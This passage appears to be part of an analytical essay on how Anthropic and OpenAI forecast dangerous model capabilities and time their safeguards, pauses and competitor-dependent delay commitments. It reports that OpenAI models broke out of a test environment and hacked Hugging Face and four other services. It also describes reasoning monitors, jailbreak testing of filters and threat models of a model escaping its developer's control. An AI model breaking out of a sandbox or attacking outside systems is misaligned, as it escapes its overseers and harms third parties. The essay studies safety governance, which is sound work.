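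The double-buffer argument is weaker because it requires both buffers to exist, and Anthropic admitted five months later that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin.

The strength of the critic's argument depends on whether the company can correct a mistake. While Anthropic controls a model, it can retest the model in three months and add protections, so waiting does little harm. If someone has stolen the weights, a later test result is useless because Anthropic can't add protections to the stolen copy. When the company decides how to secure a model or whether to publish its weights, it therefore has to forecast from the start what others will later be able to get the model to do.

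A reasonable compromise would be to let forecasts trigger only steps that take little time or money. If a forecast of 30% led to another round of tests after one month, forecasters would have little reason to distort it. A company could also ask outsiders who gain nothing from a release to make the most important forecasts.

The exchange also showed that the forecasters may have been answering different questions, which would make their forecasts impossible to score. The report referred to the "current" yellow lines, but the employee had been forecasting for lines that Anthropic had yet to write, and thought some colleagues might have had the existing ones in mind. He added that his calibration training had taught him to avoid very low probabilities, so the 5% for cyberattack may partly reflect habit.

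### ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's next public forecast of this kind had no percentage, but the company did act on it. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged the model far enough from the thresholds to keep its ordinary safeguards. It had tested six versions during training, and performance had improved in every domain. In trials, the model had also given people some help with harmless stand-ins for weapons work. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* said there was a "substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards".

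After that launch, Anthropic decided to apply the stronger protections to its next top model even if it had not established that they were necessary. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted to be ready before it had to be, and that it wanted to start learning early because it expected the first version of the protections to need revision. Before the new launch, Anthropic tested the new filters on an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Outside hackers tried to get past them, and Anthropic paid for the weaknesses they reported.

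Claude Opus 4 followed in May, about three months after the forecast. It did clearly better than its predecessor on several tasks related to biological weapons, including acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic still didn't know whether the model had crossed the threshold, but wrote in the system card that it could not "clearly rule out" the risk, so it activated ASL-3 provisionally. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time under the old safeguards because that model had improved much less.

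The forecast was useful but hard to call right or wrong. Anthropic had predicted that its next model might *require* the safeguards, and it later found that it couldn't rule this out. The phrase "our next model" was also vague, because Anthropic released two models together and only one got the new protections.

Anthropic could not have built all the new safeguards from scratch in three months. They included filters on the model's inputs and outputs, limits on how much data could leave the company's systems, and a rule that two people must approve sensitive actions. Anthropic had been working on the standard for at least a year, and had warned in 2024 that the security part would change every aspect of its employees' daily work. It used the February forecast to decide when to finish and where to apply the safeguards, but it had decided to start building them much earlier, on weaker evidence.

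On 14 May, shortly before the launch, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard itself by removing protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained in its changelog that the danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. That argument is plausible, but a change made so close to the launch invites the suspicion that Anthropic was short of time and narrowed the requirement instead of finishing the work.

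Anthropic has kept the protections since. Its policy of July 2026 promises to maintain or improve them, though specific measures may change.

### OpenAI's warnings about biology

In early 2025, OpenAI began to warn that its models were getting close to its High threshold in biology, though its current model was still below it. Its *Deep research System Card* (2025), dated 25 February, rated a new research tool Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed release only if the risk after safeguards was Medium or lower.

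The warning became more definite on 18 June. eWeek reported at the time that OpenAI expected its upcoming models to reach High. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, the company was already putting safeguards in place while it was still investing in laboratory studies of what novices could do with a model's help. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that OpenAI also planned a July meeting with non-profits and government researchers.

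ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user, was released that same July as the first model under the new safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes the decision to treat the model as High in biology and chemistry. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called its approach precautionary. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5* described the same decision in almost the same words for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

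The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models described earlier suggests that the precaution may have been unnecessary, but OpenAI couldn't have known this in July 2025 because the results came out in 2026. A company that insisted on such evidence before acting would have left its models unprotected for most of a year. Because the safeguards were already built, $C$ in the rule now included only running costs and wrongly blocked requests, so even a fairly small chance of real danger justified using them.

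A precautionary classification can leave the original forecast unresolved, because once the safeguards are running, the company has less reason to pay for the expensive study that would show whether it needed them. The phrase "cannot rule out" also covers a wide range of probabilities. One careful evaluator might use it at 5%, and another only at 40%. If companies attached a probability to the phrase, outsiders could compare their precautionary classifications.

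### OpenAI's warnings about cyberattack

The cybersecurity case moved faster, and by its end OpenAI was pausing parts of its training. In December 2025 the company reported that its models' success rate on hacking challenges had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, and said it would plan as if each new model could reach High. On 5 February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. The forecast gave about two months' notice. Its form was sensible because it specified what OpenAI would assume until tests showed otherwise, rather than naming a date.

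OpenAI had much less notice of the next threshold, Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from only a general goal. OpenAI had assessed its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Then, over a few days in early August, tests of an unreleased model called Astra showed large advances in programming and hacking. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

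That conclusion came from expert judgement and tests of an existing model. OpenAI had published no forecast that its next model might be Critical, although the UK AI Security Institute's figures suggested this possibility. The best models that spring had already exceeded a trend with a doubling time of under five months.

Because the Critical level calls for safeguards during development, OpenAI responded to the finding by immediately pausing all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring the model's reasoning for dangerous actions wherever the model worked as an agent, and planned tests by government agencies and selected safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models because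 of cyber risk.

#### The pause announced on 18 August

A second cause of the best-known pause was an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. Astra was not involved, so less capable models had caused a serious incident before OpenAI raised the possibility of Critical capability.

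OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained the company's response to both events. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to check its models' behaviour and its safeguards. A significant amount of other work on Astra had to wait until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems.

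A company could have built many of these measures in advance. Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and did not cover all tool use. Afterwards, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools in models at least as capable as Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity.

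This applies the decision rule on a small scale. Stopping one activity for an hour is a minor disruption, so an unresolved suspicion is enough to justify it. OpenAI also estimated that the safeguard itself uses about 20% as much computation as running the models it monitors. That is a lot for a precaution, but apparently much less of a burden than the alternative, since the company said the engineering work after July brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

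On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. Two days later it began releasing the model with its most powerful hacking abilities restricted. The weeks-long delay before release served its only purpose, giving the company time to finish safeguards, but the company had to do that work with the model already in its laboratory.

#### How much time the warnings gave

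| Warning | What followed | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025: the next model may require ASL-3 | ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, as a precaution | About 3 months |
| OpenAI, June 2025: upcoming models expected to reach High in biology | ChatGPT agent treated as High, as a precaution | About 1 month, or about 5 from the first warnings |
| OpenAI, December 2025: plan as if each new model could be High in cybersecurity | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High, as a precaution | About 2 months |
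| OpenAI, 7 August 2026: cannot rule out Critical for Astra | Astra classified as Critical | 25 days |

The last row differs from the others because the company was describing a model it already had. Anthropic needed more than seven months to build the method for finding jailbreaks described at the start, and none of these warnings would have left enough time for a project that long. They were most useful when a company had already started such work and needed to know which model to protect first.

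A company also publishes a warning only at the last stage of its thinking, and its staff may have begun to worry months earlier. Outsiders cannot tell how much use companies made of the time between the first private forecast and the public one.

### Delays that depend on competitors

In its earlier policies, Anthropic undertook to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, whatever other companies did. In version 3.4, its firm commitments to delay depend on them. Two situations oblige it to delay if necessary, and each includes a forecast:

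- Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research), and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. It must then have a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and must delay until it does, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match their level of protection, and delay until it can.

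In a third situation, a competitor has adopted a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Here Anthropic promises a significant effort but not a delay.

The policy defines neither "soon" nor "significant lead", and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies. The first situation is especially hard to establish. Suppose Anthropic has five serious competitors and thinks each has a 10% chance of building such a model within six months. If the chances are independent, the probability that none of them succeeds is $0.9^5$, or about 59%, which is not clear evidence. To be 95% sure that none will succeed, Anthropic would need to put each competitor's chance at about 1%. Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic will rarely be able to justify an estimate that low.

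In November 2026, Anthropic declared its research threshold met because of models it expected to build. This arguably satisfied the first half of the first condition, that a highly capable model is imminent. Whether the policy then required Anthropic to delay would depend on how far behind it believed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and its other competitors were.

#### The case for the condition

Anthropic argues that the danger to society comes from the whole industry. It says that if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, those careless companies will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the chance to study the most advanced models and influence the rules.

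The decision rule supports part of this. In the earlier example, harm from an unprotected model is $40 million a month and a delay costs $100 million. If a competitor will release an equally dangerous model in one month, a delay prevents at most $40 million in harm, so it isn't worthwhile even if the danger is certain. If the nearest competitor is six months behind, a delay of that length could prevent $240 million in harm, so it is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above about 42%. The calculation should therefore include a forecast about competitors.

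Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the old promise was less binding than it looked. The company was free to revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. On this view, the new version states openly what would probably have happened anyway.

#### The case against it

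The calculation fits misuse much better than accidents. If a criminal can get the same help from another company's model next month, Anthropic's restraint achieves little. But if the danger is that a model escapes control inside the company that built it, a competitor's equally risky model adds to the danger without making Anthropic's any safer, so a delay by one company still removes one possible source of disaster.

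The forecast is also easy to bias. Anthropic has to judge how close its competitors are without seeing their best models, and it has an incentive to conclude that they are close behind. Underestimating its lead lets it continue as before, while overestimating it might cause an unnecessary delay. The employee who objected to a pause triggered by internal probabilities was worried about the same incentive, but here the stakes are higher and the evidence is weaker.

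If every company reasoned this way, none would have a duty to delay in a close race, even if all would prefer to slow down together. The second situation is meant to solve this, because companies that can show each other strong safeguards would have to keep to them. But Anthropic needs strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one careless or secretive company is enough to end the obligation.

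Events in 2026 suggest that companies can briefly delay training on their own. OpenAI paused some of its training in August. Anthropic did not join it, and claimed that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Later in the year, Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks. Its policy allows this, as an April amendment clarified that it may pause outside the listed situations and would strongly consider doing so. But these delays were a matter of weeks, and Axios noted in August that neither company was stopping, so they are poor evidence of what either would do if its safeguards needed another year.

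One internal check applies when Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and justifies continuing partly by comparing itself with competitors. Anthropic must then explain in its Risk Report how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and how much the comparison mattered. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report, but if the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body with oversight of the policy) must both approve it. These approvers have less stake in the next release, but they rely on the same incomplete information about competitors. An outside reviewer with access to unreleased models at several companies could judge who is ahead far better than any one company can.
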